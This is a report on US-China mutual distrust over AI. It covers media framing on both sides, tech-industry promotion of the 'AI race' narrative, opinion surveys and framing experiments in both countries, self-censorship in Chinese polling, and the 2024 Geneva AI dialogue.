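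Chinese writers often have real American remarks to quote. In July 2026 the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily published *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (Liang and Hu, 2026), a response to Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Mast had called the United States the "superhero" of global AI and China the "supervillain". The article also quoted Bessent's view that China surpassing the United States in AI was the "biggest risk", ahead of safety and job losses. It gave readers a hostile picture of American politicians, drawn mostly from Mast's and Bessent's own remarks.

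### The conditions each press works under

The Communist Party controls China's main news organisations, and propaganda officials tell editors which stories to promote and which to drop. People's Daily exists to convey the Party's priorities. Lingua Sinica counted Xi's name in close to 600 of the paper's headlines in 2025, more than three times as many as for Premier Li Qiang. Business and technology sites have more freedom to criticise products and companies, though not the leadership. If ten state newspapers print the same view of an American policy, they may all be following one instruction, in which case a content analysis would count the same opinion ten times.

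American newspapers often contradict the government, but they become alike by relying on the same sources. In the study of 2,106 articles, companies supplied the main frame in 43% of cases, governments in 31%, and academics and other experts in 10%. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three American dailies, found that they were mostly cautious about AI, but that articles were more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or sellers.

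Newspapers also need readers, and a contest makes a better headline than a difference in business strategy. An Australian news site republished a Washington Post article under the headline *In AI race vs US, China eyes victory in lower prices*. The article reports that Chinese AI leaders increasingly see themselves in a different race from the Americans, one to spread cheap and "good enough" models. Someone who read only the headline would have missed this main point. Newspaper owners can also have their own interests. The Post belongs to Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, which sells AI services.

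Reporters from each country also have trouble getting into the other. In March 2020 Washington limited how many people Chinese state media could employ in the United States, and Beijing then expelled American reporters from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. A later agreement restored some visas. In 2025 Viola Zhou, who covers Chinese technology for the news site Rest of World, told CJR, an American journalism review, that visas were still very hard to get. Chinese citizens usually cannot work in China as correspondents for foreign outlets. Many reporters therefore cover China by phone and by following people online.

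Zhou added that Chinese founders avoid foreign reporters because they fear anything they say will become part of "a US-China story". This probably makes the problem worse, because when Chinese engineers keep quiet, American officials and competitors do most of the talking about them. Zhou read DeepSeek researchers' posts on X and found them proud of a scientific advance and eager to discuss it with engineers at American companies. Researchers who post on an American site may be friendlier to America than their colleagues, but American readers rarely heard even from them.

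Ordinary readers have even less contact with the other country's press. China blocks the websites of all three American newspapers, and few Americans read Chinese. China Focus' *How Media Shapes Public Perceptions in the U.S. and China* gives an example from each side. American outlets reported at length on Chinese migrants who travelled through Latin America to the US border, a journey called *zouxian*, or "walking the line", in Chinese. A search for the term on mainstream Chinese news platforms found articles about workers inspecting power lines. Meanwhile, Chinese social media users were widely discussing an American "kill line", the point at which one unexpected bill ruins a household. When a Chinese journalist asked Bessent about it at Davos in January 2026, he did not seem to know the term.

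### Who spread the race story in America

Before 2016, a Google search for "AI arms race" found fewer than 300 results. The phrase spread after China published its 2017 plan, and researchers disagree about who did most to spread it. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) attributes the similar idea of an AI cold war largely to governments and policy commentators who see AI as a matter of national security. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* puts more emphasis on technology companies.

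Companies used the argument early. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. When the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about Facebook's misuse of personal data, he warned that restricting American work on things like facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

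Military suppliers made a similar case. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang bought a full-page ad in the Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War".

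Others used the race to oppose regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House suggestions for the AI Action Plan, including building data centres faster and letting developers train models on copyrighted work. The submission mentioned China more than 30 times. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that OpenAI warned of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google described a "global AI competition" that policy would decide.

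Companies have used the race story to support opposite policies. Anthropic has argued for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia has argued that America wins by selling its technology to everyone. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

Companies have used the argument that America is in an AI race with China to ask for things they wanted, but it is much harder to show that politicians agreed because of it. California's governor vetoed the state's AI safety bill, but he said he did so because it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them for anything risky. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that America would otherwise lose the race, and the Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1.

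Companies are also hard to separate from the state. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, led the official commission that in 2021 called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. Several of Trump's AI advisers came from technology investment. *Analysis of the U.S. AI Policymaking Community's Discourse on China*, a Chinese study that searched a large collection of policy texts, found that American policymakers regularly paired China with Russia and described China negatively.

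Transformer discloses its own interests. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has also funded CSET and RAND and has close links with Anthropic. The article is more credible because it criticises this network along with the others. But it draws on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it is not independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the race story is largely a Western construction.

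### The Build American AI campaign

In 2026 the race story reached the general public through social media. Early in May the American journalist Taylor Lorenz reported that a group called Build American AI had hired a marketing firm to run a campaign through influencers. People's Daily Online (2026) retold her findings in June. The influencers praised American AI and presented Chinese AI as a threat to national security, personal data, jobs and the wellbeing of young people.

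Build American AI is the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, a political fund started in 2025 by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the AI industry and to oppose policies it says would help China gain superiority.

A campaign like this could affect distrust differently from a newspaper article, because followers often treat an influencer as a friend and may not realise that someone has paid for the opinion. The message about young people has little to do with a race between countries, which suggests that the organisers were looking for whatever would worry each audience most. It is unclear how many people saw the posts or whether the posts changed anyone's mind.

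People's Daily Online, the Party's website, used the story for its own purposes. It quoted Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, who said such campaigns aim to bring about tougher sanctions and protect the market share of American firms. It also listed Anthropic's complaints about copying as part of the "China threat" story, without discussing whether they were true. Its best evidence came from an American reporter, though a Chinese reporter who exposed a similar campaign by Beijing would have struggled to publish it in China.

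### The companies' case that the competition is real

American companies say they are describing a real competitor, and their warnings can be right even if the companies profit from them. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that America and everyone else would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). Chinese models are close behind the best American ones and already have American users such as Airbnb.

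But companies often move from one kind of race to another. Cherie Shi, a manager at the Chinese developer MiniMax, told The Washington Post that what counts is "how many people in the real world are actually using our models every day". David Sacks, while he was Trump's AI adviser, said that winning meant the world would run on American technology. This contest for users is plainly under way, but several companies can do well in it at once, as phone and car makers do, so it is poor evidence for a race to superintelligence with a single winner.

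Chinese developers also face regulation, which further weakens the argument that rules would slow American developers while Chinese ones were free to go faster. Since 2023, Chinese companies that offer chatbots to the public have had to pass security assessments and register with the Cyberspace Administration. Many of these rules concern censorship rather than safety, but following them still takes time and money.

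### Chinese state messages abroad

China also promotes its view of AI to foreigners, mostly in the open. China Media Project, which monitors Chinese media, describes AI as a centrepiece of the country's "global influence strategy". When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Chinese diplomats, embassies and state media promoted it on Western social networks as a challenge to American dominance, according to the research company Graphika. Beijing was therefore also spreading a version of the race story, in which China was catching up.

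The usual message from Chinese state media is friendlier. The People's Daily Online article about Build American AI was in English, and much of it described Chinese gifts to poorer countries, such as weather-warning software for Djibouti and Mongolia. *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says* (Tian, 2026) reports that People's Daily called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Chinese state media can criticise Washington and offer to work with it in the same week, and Americans who already distrust Beijing tend to treat the offer as propaganda.

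Some Americans accuse China of secret campaigns as well. Doug Kelly runs the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, which is building many data centres. He said that Chinese propagandists were running a coordinated effort to persuade Americans to stop building them. His accusation resembles the ones that Siegel collected. Secret Chinese campaigns do exist on other subjects. In 2023 Meta removed more than 7,000 Facebook accounts that it linked to Chinese law enforcement. Kelly's claim is therefore possible, but many Americans have their own reasons to object to a data centre near their homes.

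The United States has done this too. In 2024 Reuters reported that the Central Intelligence Agency had used false online identities, starting in 2019, to turn Chinese public opinion against China's government. Chinese officials therefore have some basis for suspecting covert American involvement in online criticism.

### The slowdown proposal of September 2026

On September 12th 2026 Amodei published his essay calling for slower AI development, which Altman and Elon Musk endorsed. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Amodei also urged the US government to keep China from getting advanced chips and chipmaking machines, and to act against smuggling and the renting of data centres abroad. A coder would have had trouble choosing one frame for the essay, because Amodei both proposed cooperation with China and described it as a threat.

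Speaking at his golf resort in Ireland, Trump rejected an AI slowdown and said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also portrayed the campaign for a slowdown as a conspiracy that benefited China. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) quotes European governments as saying that halting AI was not an option either. Some of Trump's allies called the company leaders' fears overblown or self-serving (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

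In Beijing, Global Times reached the opposite conclusion about who would benefit. Its editorial said the essay might look like a rational statement about safety, but its real aim was "to attempt to curb China's AI development", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Chinese state media also called the essay "hypocritical and short-sighted", The News International's *China state media slams Anthropic’s AI slowdown call as ‘Cold War’ strategy* (2026) reports.

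Trump said a slowdown would help China, while Global Times said it would hold China back. Trump had in mind a slowdown by American companies alone, which would let China catch up, and Global Times had in mind one by everyone with the chip controls still in place, which would probably preserve America's lead. Both described the version in which their own country would lose, as one would expect if they distrusted the other side.

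American outlets opened the story differently, but Fortune and ABC News both gave readers some idea of why Beijing might object. Fortune's *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) began with public alarm over a former Anthropic researcher's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. It then described Altman's suggestion that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal, and explained that many in China saw the proposal as an attempt to preserve the American lead. ABC News reported Amodei's support for chip restrictions alongside his call for Chinese cooperation. Global Times acknowledged the safety argument mainly to dismiss it as a disguise, although the chip restrictions it objected to were in the essay.

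Even a direct quotation can mean different things in different contexts. On September 14th Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, complained of "fear-mongering". Forlini placed the remark in a passage about both leaders rejecting a slowdown and said that Guo was referring to the current discussion in the United States, so a reader could easily conclude that Beijing thought the dangers of AI were exaggerated. The News International, a Pakistani newspaper, presented the complaint as an answer to Amodei's warning about China and his support for chip restrictions, so its readers would more likely conclude that Beijing objected to being called a danger. Guo also said that fear-mongering would "hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance", which fits either interpretation.

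Less than two weeks later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up their AI dialogue. Forlini was right that they would not agree to slow down, but someone who had followed only Trump's posts or the Global Times editorials would have had little reason to expect even a dialogue.

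## Opinion surveys and survey experiments

Xiaojun Li, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, surveyed people in the United States and China about whom they trusted to lead the global governance of AI. In *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (2026), he reports that both groups trusted their own government most and the rival government least, with the European Union, technology firms and research institutes in between. Li presented results in Singapore in May 2025 as *Public Trust Toward Global AI Governance in Geopolitical Rivals* (2025), so his respondents answered before Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips, and long before the FBI and the NSA accused Chinese laboratories of distillation.

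Li had expected this ranking. He argued that citizens trust their own country more than others, and that the gap is widest for a rival that seems hostile or untrustworthy. The similarity between the two countries fits the structural explanation of distrust, but it fits the portrayal explanation just as well, because both publics had read years of unfriendly news about the other country.

People who thought AI was good for society and who supported international cooperation trusted the rival more. They also trusted most of the other organisations more, which points to a trusting disposition, or perhaps a habit of giving high scores, rather than a particular opinion of the rival. Li suggests that messages about shared benefits might narrow the gap, but his surveys could not test this because they compared people who already held different views.

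Trusting a government to lead is also different from expecting it to keep its word. An American might believe that China would honour a treaty on AI and still not want China in charge of AI worldwide.

### Trust in governments to regulate AI

Li's ranking doesn't show how much people trusted whoever came first. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that 13% of Americans trusted China to do so and 76% did not. Trust in China was higher among Americans under 35 (19%) than among those aged 50 and over (9%).

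Americans were also divided about their own government, which 44% trusted and 47% did not. Almost as many, 43%, trusted the European Union. In another survey, which asked about regulating AI "responsibly", only 31% of Americans trusted their own government, the lowest share in any country covered, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*.

Answers from other countries make it doubtful that rivalry over AI is the main cause of this distrust. Poland is not competing with China to build frontier models, yet 13% of Poles trusted China to regulate AI and 75% did not, almost the same as in the United States. In France, an American ally, 21% trusted the United States and 71% did not. Yaping Wang's argument about political systems could explain the Polish answers but not the French ones.

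Many respondents' answers about AI probably reflected how they felt about a country in general. In all 25 countries, people with a favourable view of China were more likely to trust it to regulate AI. In Turkey, for instance, 55% of those with a favourable view trusted it, compared with 21% of those with an unfavourable view.

Pew did not survey people in China for this study, and its question does not separate trust in China's competence from trust in its honesty. A respondent could answer "no" because she thought Chinese regulators were incompetent, disliked censorship or expected Beijing to cheat.

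General feelings about a country can also change with events. Michigan Public (2026) reports that in a later Pew survey, people in 25 of 36 countries and territories viewed China more favourably than the United States, while the reverse was true in only six. Pew carried out the survey between February and May 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

### Chinese opinion of the United States

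The best-known Chinese survey on these subjects comes from Xiao Qian's research centre at Tsinghua University, the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which surveyed 2,000 adults online in July and September 2025. According to CISS's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), 79% said the United States was trying to contain China's development and rise, while 13% thought it wanted healthy competition and 15% cooperation for common prosperity. This question comes closer to measuring distrust than Pew's because it is about the other side's aims, though it does not mention AI.

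CISS also asked respondents to rate how much 17 problems threatened China, on a scale from 1 to 5. Strategic competition with the United States came first, averaging 3.60. A technological blockade scored 3.28, the use of AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields 3.05, and uncontrolled AGI or superintelligence 2.86. About 44% of respondents rated a blockade as a high or very high threat, compared with 30% for uncontrolled AI. Chinese officials have the same priorities. Chen Yixin, for example, included American technology restrictions among his six risks but left out loss of control.

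Average favourability towards the United States rose from 1.85 out of 5 in 2024 to 2.38 in 2025. Some of the rise may be due to CISS adding neutral and "don't know" options to some questions and then adjusting the older results to match. CISS's 2024 survey found that hostility was aimed at the American government rather than ordinary Americans.

The Carter Center, an American non-profit organisation, and Emory University surveyed 2,506 Chinese adults between October 2025 and January 2026. *Threat and Opportunity* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports that 73% considered the United States a threat to China's national security, up from 61% in a smaller pilot survey in summer 2025. The figure rose even though Trump and Xi had agreed a trade truce in autumn 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that distrust falls when conduct improves. However, a truce may take longer than two months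 to affect public opinion.

Zeller and colleagues asked respondents who saw a threat what the threat was. Of these, 83% chose Taiwan, 80% chose American economic influence, and only 31% chose political values such as democracy. This counts against the idea that a clash of political systems is the main source of Chinese distrust, although people in China have good reason to be careful when a stranger asks them about democracy.

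People saw shared interests as well as a threat, just as players in a stag hunt can have a common interest and still distrust each other. In the same survey, 68% said the two countries had common interests in technological innovation, and 71% said so of global security.

### Who people think is ahead

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 American adults conducted in late June 2026. In the survey, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% said the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure. Most respondents who named a leader therefore chose China, although its best models were slightly behind those of the United States.

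A poll released a week before Pew began its survey had the opposite result. Public First, a British research firm, questioned more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. According to Wilkins, in *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI*, 51% of American respondents said the United States was leading, 24% said China was, and 25% did not know.

The answer options may explain part of the difference. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) includes the option that the two countries are "about equally advanced", while Public First's American figures add up to 100% without such an option. But even if everyone who chose that option in Pew's survey had picked the United States instead, the US total would have been only 30%, behind China's 36%. The wording of the questions, or the way each firm found its respondents, must account for the rest. Neither figure is a safe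 guide to what Americans believe until someone tests both questions on the same people.

Reports of the Public First poll also exaggerated China's lead abroad. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* said that "a clear majority" in 11 countries put China ahead. In Britain, 44% put China ahead and 26% the United States, and in Canada 40% and 27%, so China led in both countries without a majority. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* points out that Public First did not poll in China.

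Believing that China is ahead doesn't seem to make Americans more supportive of the AI race. In Pew's survey, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think the United States led (17% against 9%), but also more likely to call American leadership extremely or very important (54% against 34%). If fear of falling behind drove support for the race, Democrats should have rated leadership as more important. Party loyalty is a simpler explanation, since a Republican president had made winning the race a policy.

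### Support for the race, and its price

In Pew's June survey, 43% of Americans called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% said it mattered little or not at all. The share calling it extremely or very important was 56% among those aged 65 and over and 26% among adults under 30.

RAND surveyed 2,000 Americans in the spring of 2025 and concluded, in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), that the public agreed with the White House that AI was a contest the country must win. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more, and 37% rated it 10. The figures for concern about China becoming the leader were almost identical. RAND's result differs less from Pew's than it appears to, because 77% of Pew's respondents called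 leadership at least somewhat important.

People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership, but they were not noticeably more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND inferred that the worry came from wider attitudes to China rather than from fears about AI. This agrees with Pew's finding that trust on AI follows general feelings about a country. But the lack of a link with familiarity is weak evidence for RAND's inference, because someone can fear a Chinese lead in AI without knowing much about chatbots.

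Neither survey measured what people would give up to keep the lead. The polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about that trade-off in April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Support was lower among Republicans than Democrats, but more Republicans supported stricter rules than opposed them. The firm had found much the same a year earlier, when it asked about rules that would make American companies less competitive.

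In March 2026 another poll found more support for AI guardrails and copyright protection than for the view that America must lead China in technology. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, notes that the poll was commissioned by a coalition of creative organisations, which want stricter rules themselves.

These results weaken the claim, often made by companies and politicians, that voters would not forgive rules that helped China. They do not show that voters trust China, since a voter who accepts the risk of falling behind may fear American AI companies more than Chinese ones. Change Research's 2025 survey also found majority support for slowing China's AI development, so Chinese people who suspect the United States of wanting to hold their country back would be right about most of the voters surveyed.

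Voters might also answer differently if the loss were real. "Potentially" losing a lead is easier to accept in a survey than after a Chinese model has helped someone break into an American hospital.

### National or international rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, studied such choices with a conjoint experiment. In December 2025 they surveyed about 2,000 people in each of seven countries, including the United States and China. Respondents saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and chose the one they preferred from each. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Researchers can compare many of these answers to estimate how much each feature matters without asking about it directly.

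Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. Americans showed one of the strongest preferences for safety. Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but so slightly that the result could be due to chance.

People in Brazil, Britain, Germany, India and South Africa preferred international rules. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. An agreement on frontier AI would depend mostly on the United States and China, whose people were the least interested in one. Distrust of the rival could explain this, but citizens of a powerful country may also think it can write better rules alone. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that national competitive positions shape such preferences.

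### Three attitudes that polls run together

The surveys show that fear of AI, distrust of the other government and support for competing are separate attitudes, though news reports often treat them as one.

| Attitude | Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 50% more concerned than excited, 10% more excited (Poushter and colleagues) | 80% of students at two top universities expected more good than harm (Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*) |
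| Trust in the other government | 13% trusted China to regulate AI effectively (Poushter and colleagues) | 79% thought the US was trying to contain China (CISS) |
| Support for competing | 43% called leading in AI extremely or very important (Pew Research Center) | 85% supported countermeasures against American trade policy (CISS) |

The table's two columns are not strictly comparable because the questions differ. Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024, who are hardly typical of China's population. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which compares more countries, also places China among the most optimistic about AI. Chinese people evidently like AI much more than Americans do, but that has not made them trust the American government.

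There is less evidence on whether ordinary Chinese people want to win a race for AI. Support for trade countermeasures is a poor proxy, since someone can support retaliation against tariffs without caring who has the best model. Smeltz and Dong's *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* used parallel surveys and found that the Chinese public valued leadership in general more than the American public did.

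People can distrust a country and still use its products. In Public First's poll, most of those who distrusted American models were still using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. RAND notes that DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in America after its release in January 2025, though most Americans would presumably have said then that they did not trust China with AI. American Compass, an advocacy think tank, found that most Americans were sceptical of sharing technology with China, but that even the people it classed as China hawks preferred closer economic cooperation to further separation by 55% to 24%.

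People who fear AI may still support its military use. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about six military uses of AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) found that support was highest among those who thought AI was beneficial, followed by those with hawkish views on foreign policy. The researchers had expected people who saw AI as risky to be less supportive, but they were slightly more supportive. One possible reason is that people who think AI is dangerous want their own country to have it before an enemy does. If so, warnings about AI could increase support for an arms race as well as for safety rules.

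Fully autonomous killing was the least popular use in every country. On that subject, at least, American and Chinese opinion fits the understanding on human control of military AI that Bessent announced after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

Only 5% of Americans surveyed by the Annenberg Public Policy Center thought AI would improve relations between the United States and China, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*.

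### Experiments with messages about a race

Surveys like these record what people believe but cannot show why. Researchers can investigate the reasons by giving randomly chosen groups different messages and comparing their answers. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran such an experiment in 2018 and published the results in 2019 in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of their GovAI report.

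Zhang and Dafoe told all their American respondents that leading analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. A control group read nothing more. Three other groups each read a short news article:

- One quoted a senior national security official who said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- One quoted Elon Musk on the danger that an arms race would increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
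- One gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

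On average, Americans weakly agreed with both the statement supporting military investment and the one supporting cooperation. The nationalist article and the Hawking article made no clear difference to agreement with either. The Musk article reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, according to GovAI, but did not clearly increase support for cooperation. This result is odd because the Hawking article carried the same warning. Three articles and two statements gave six comparisons, so one could have stood out by chance.

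Even the control group had read that a race was beginning, so the experiment tested how an argument about the race affects people who already think there is one. It could not test the effect of race framing itself, although it is sometimes taken as such a test. Zhang and Dafoe also measured support for policies, which is different from belief about China's intentions.

They also asked a question closer to Kydd's idea of trust, which was how likely it was that the two countries could cooperate on particular AI problems. The average answer was 48% for making AI systems share human values and 40% for preventing surveillance that violates civil liberties. Both are below the two-thirds that a government would need in the first version of the restraint game, and far above the one in nine that Katzke and Futerman's payoffs require. The comparison is loose because respondents were estimating whether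 both countries would cooperate, not whether China would.

### Newer experiments on news and distrust

CISS's 2025 survey included an experiment in which one group read nothing and three others read positive, negative or neutral news reports about US-China trade. All four groups then rated the United States out of 100. The average was 40.7 for those who read nothing, 35.3 after negative news, 48.1 after positive news and 49.8 after neutral news. If CISS divided its 2,000 respondents evenly, gaps of this size are unlikely to be due to chance.

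Negative news thus seems to have made people colder towards the United States, as the portrayal explanation predicts. But neutral reports improved ratings slightly more than positive ones did, and 57% of those who read nothing were unwilling to study, work or live in the United States, a higher share than in any other group, including those who read negative news. Either almost any report made the United States seem more normal, or the groups differed before they read anything. If they did differ, that would also cast doubt on the ratings.

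There is stronger evidence that Chinese state media can change minds. Researchers showed people in China television news segments on issues where the government had substantially changed its position. Viewers moved towards the new position whatever they had thought before, on both foreign and domestic policy, and the effect was still there up to 48 hours later. If Beijing decided to describe the United States as a partner on AI safety, many people would probably become less suspicious, at least for a while.

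In *Interpersonal Expression of Anti-Foreign Sentiment*, Sichen Li and Weiyi Shi describe an experiment run simultaneously in the United States and China. Respondents in both countries viewed the other side more favourably when the researchers led them to think of its people as human beings rather than as an abstract country. This fits CISS's finding that Chinese hostility was directed at the American government. That finding also limits what such an approach can do, because an agreement on AI would depend on governments.

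In all these experiments, people read or watched something once and answered questions soon afterwards. Outside the experiments, people hear the same message for years, but they also hear opposing ones and can stop reading. The experiments make it plausible that coverage affects how Americans and Chinese feel about each other, but they do not show how much of the existing distrust over AI came from it. Only Zhang and Dafoe's experiment was about AI.

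### Whether people in China answer freely

Chinese citizens who criticise the government risk trouble, so they may hide their opinions from pollsters. China Leadership Monitor reports that scholars have run surveys in China since the 1980s and still do, despite a tighter research climate under Xi. To find out how honest the answers are, many scholars use list experiments. People in one group see three harmless statements and say how many they agree with. People in another group do the same with those three statements and a sensitive one. Nobody has to reveal which statements they agree with. If people in the first group agree with 1.5 statements on average and those in the second with 2.2, about 70% of people agree with the sensitive one.

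In 2020 researchers ran two online surveys of about 2,000 people each, using both direct questions and a list experiment. About 94% of respondents said they supported Xi's leadership when asked directly, compared with between 65% and 70% in the list experiment. The gap was larger for the statement that China's system of government was best, with support at more than 85% when asked directly and just over half in the list experiment.

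Other estimates vary. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018) found that people overstated their support by 16 to 22 percentage points. According to *Making the List*, an earlier study found a gap of only four points in trust in the government, but it used face-to-face interviews, where some people count on their fingers and so reveal their answers. Hickel's *Support for government in China* compares the results and notes that even the later, more careful studies found that most people supported the government.

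These experiments measured opinions of China's own government. Speaking well of America is probably less risky than criticising Xi, but some respondents may still think hostility is the safe answer. In a 2025 survey by the Carter Center and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, Chinese respondents named Russia and North Korea as China's closest friends. The Star's *What do ordinary Chinese think of US rivalry* (2025) reports that survey co-author Yawei Liu said the answer about Russia went against common sense in China, and that he and his colleagues warned of self-censorship. The Chicago Council's *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* reports that 83% of respondents in the same survey did not consider the United States a friend.

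If Chinese respondents exaggerated their suspicion of America as much as Robinson and Tannenberg's respondents exaggerated support for their government, by 22 percentage points, then 57% actually thought the United States was trying to contain China and 51% considered it a threat. A 28-point correction, near the top of the published estimates, would lower those figures to 51% and 45%. Distrust would still be widespread in either case, but the size of the majority, or whether there is one, would be uncertain.

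Li's finding that people trust their own government most and the rival's least is probably reliable. The size of the gap in China is less reliable, because respondents there had reason to overstate their trust in Beijing and perhaps understate their trust in Washington. Robinson and Tannenberg warn that this kind of misreporting can make comparisons between democracies and authoritarian states misleading.

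The link Li found between support for cooperation and trust in the rival is harder to judge. Lü and Yang found that researchers usually cannot tell in advance whether dishonest answers will strengthen or weaken such a link. Beijing promotes international cooperation on AI, so expressing support for it may be a safe answer in China.

Some Chinese respondents seem unworried. Corvino and Li's students gave their account names on WeChat, a messaging app, so the researchers could pay them. In an online discussion of *Survey*, one of the researchers recalled that the students were casual about it and mostly amused, because personal surveys are so unusual in China. But the questions were about the risks of AI, a much safer subject than the Party.

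### Who takes part, and pressure in Washington

Pew recruits its American respondents from randomly chosen home addresses, so nearly every adult has a chance of taking part. CISS, the Carter Center and Lundgren and Tallberg instead set quotas to match their samples to the population on features such as age and sex. Even with quotas, people who join online panels in China may be more educated and more often online than others of the same age, and it is not obvious which way that would skew the results. In Zeller and colleagues' survey, people with more education felt warmer towards the United States but were slightly more likely to call it a threat. Among the highest earners, a small part of the sample, only 42% saw it as a threat.

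Americans can speak freely to pollsters, but those who work on China policy also feel some pressure. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500. They found a variety of opinions about China, but many described "groupthink" or what they called "hawkflation", and about a quarter of those surveyed reported professional pressure over their views. The penalty for an unpopular opinion is far smaller than in China, perhaps a missed promotion. But these professionals advise officials and sometimes become officials, so their silence may affect policy more than an evasive answer from a member of the public in either country.

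## What negotiators and participants in talks report

American and Chinese officials have held only a few meetings about AI, all in private. Outsiders learn about them from the short statements each government issues afterwards and from participants' later accounts. These sources leave out a great deal, but some come from people who had to decide how much to tell the other side and how much of its answer to believe.

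### Geneva, May 2024

The first official talks took place in Geneva on May 14th 2024. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) reports that the American team included people from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department. China sent officials from its foreign, science and industry ministries, its planning agency, its internet regulator and the Party office that coordinates foreign policy.

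Both governments called the talks constructive and agreed that AI brought risks as well as opportunities, according to *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024), published the next day. The Americans said they had also raised the "misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), but did not explain what the misuse was. China's foreign ministry said it had taken a "stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure". Beijing wanted the United Nations to lead AI governance, while the American statement called for a global consensus on safe AI but did not mention the United Nations.

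The two teams were also badly matched. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes an American group of technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, facing Chinese political and foreign-policy officials. China brought its technology ministries only in a supporting role, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Geopolitechs compares China's approach to earlier climate talks, which were partly technical and partly a way to steady the whole relationship. Washington, by contrast, wanted a specialised channel for managing risks.

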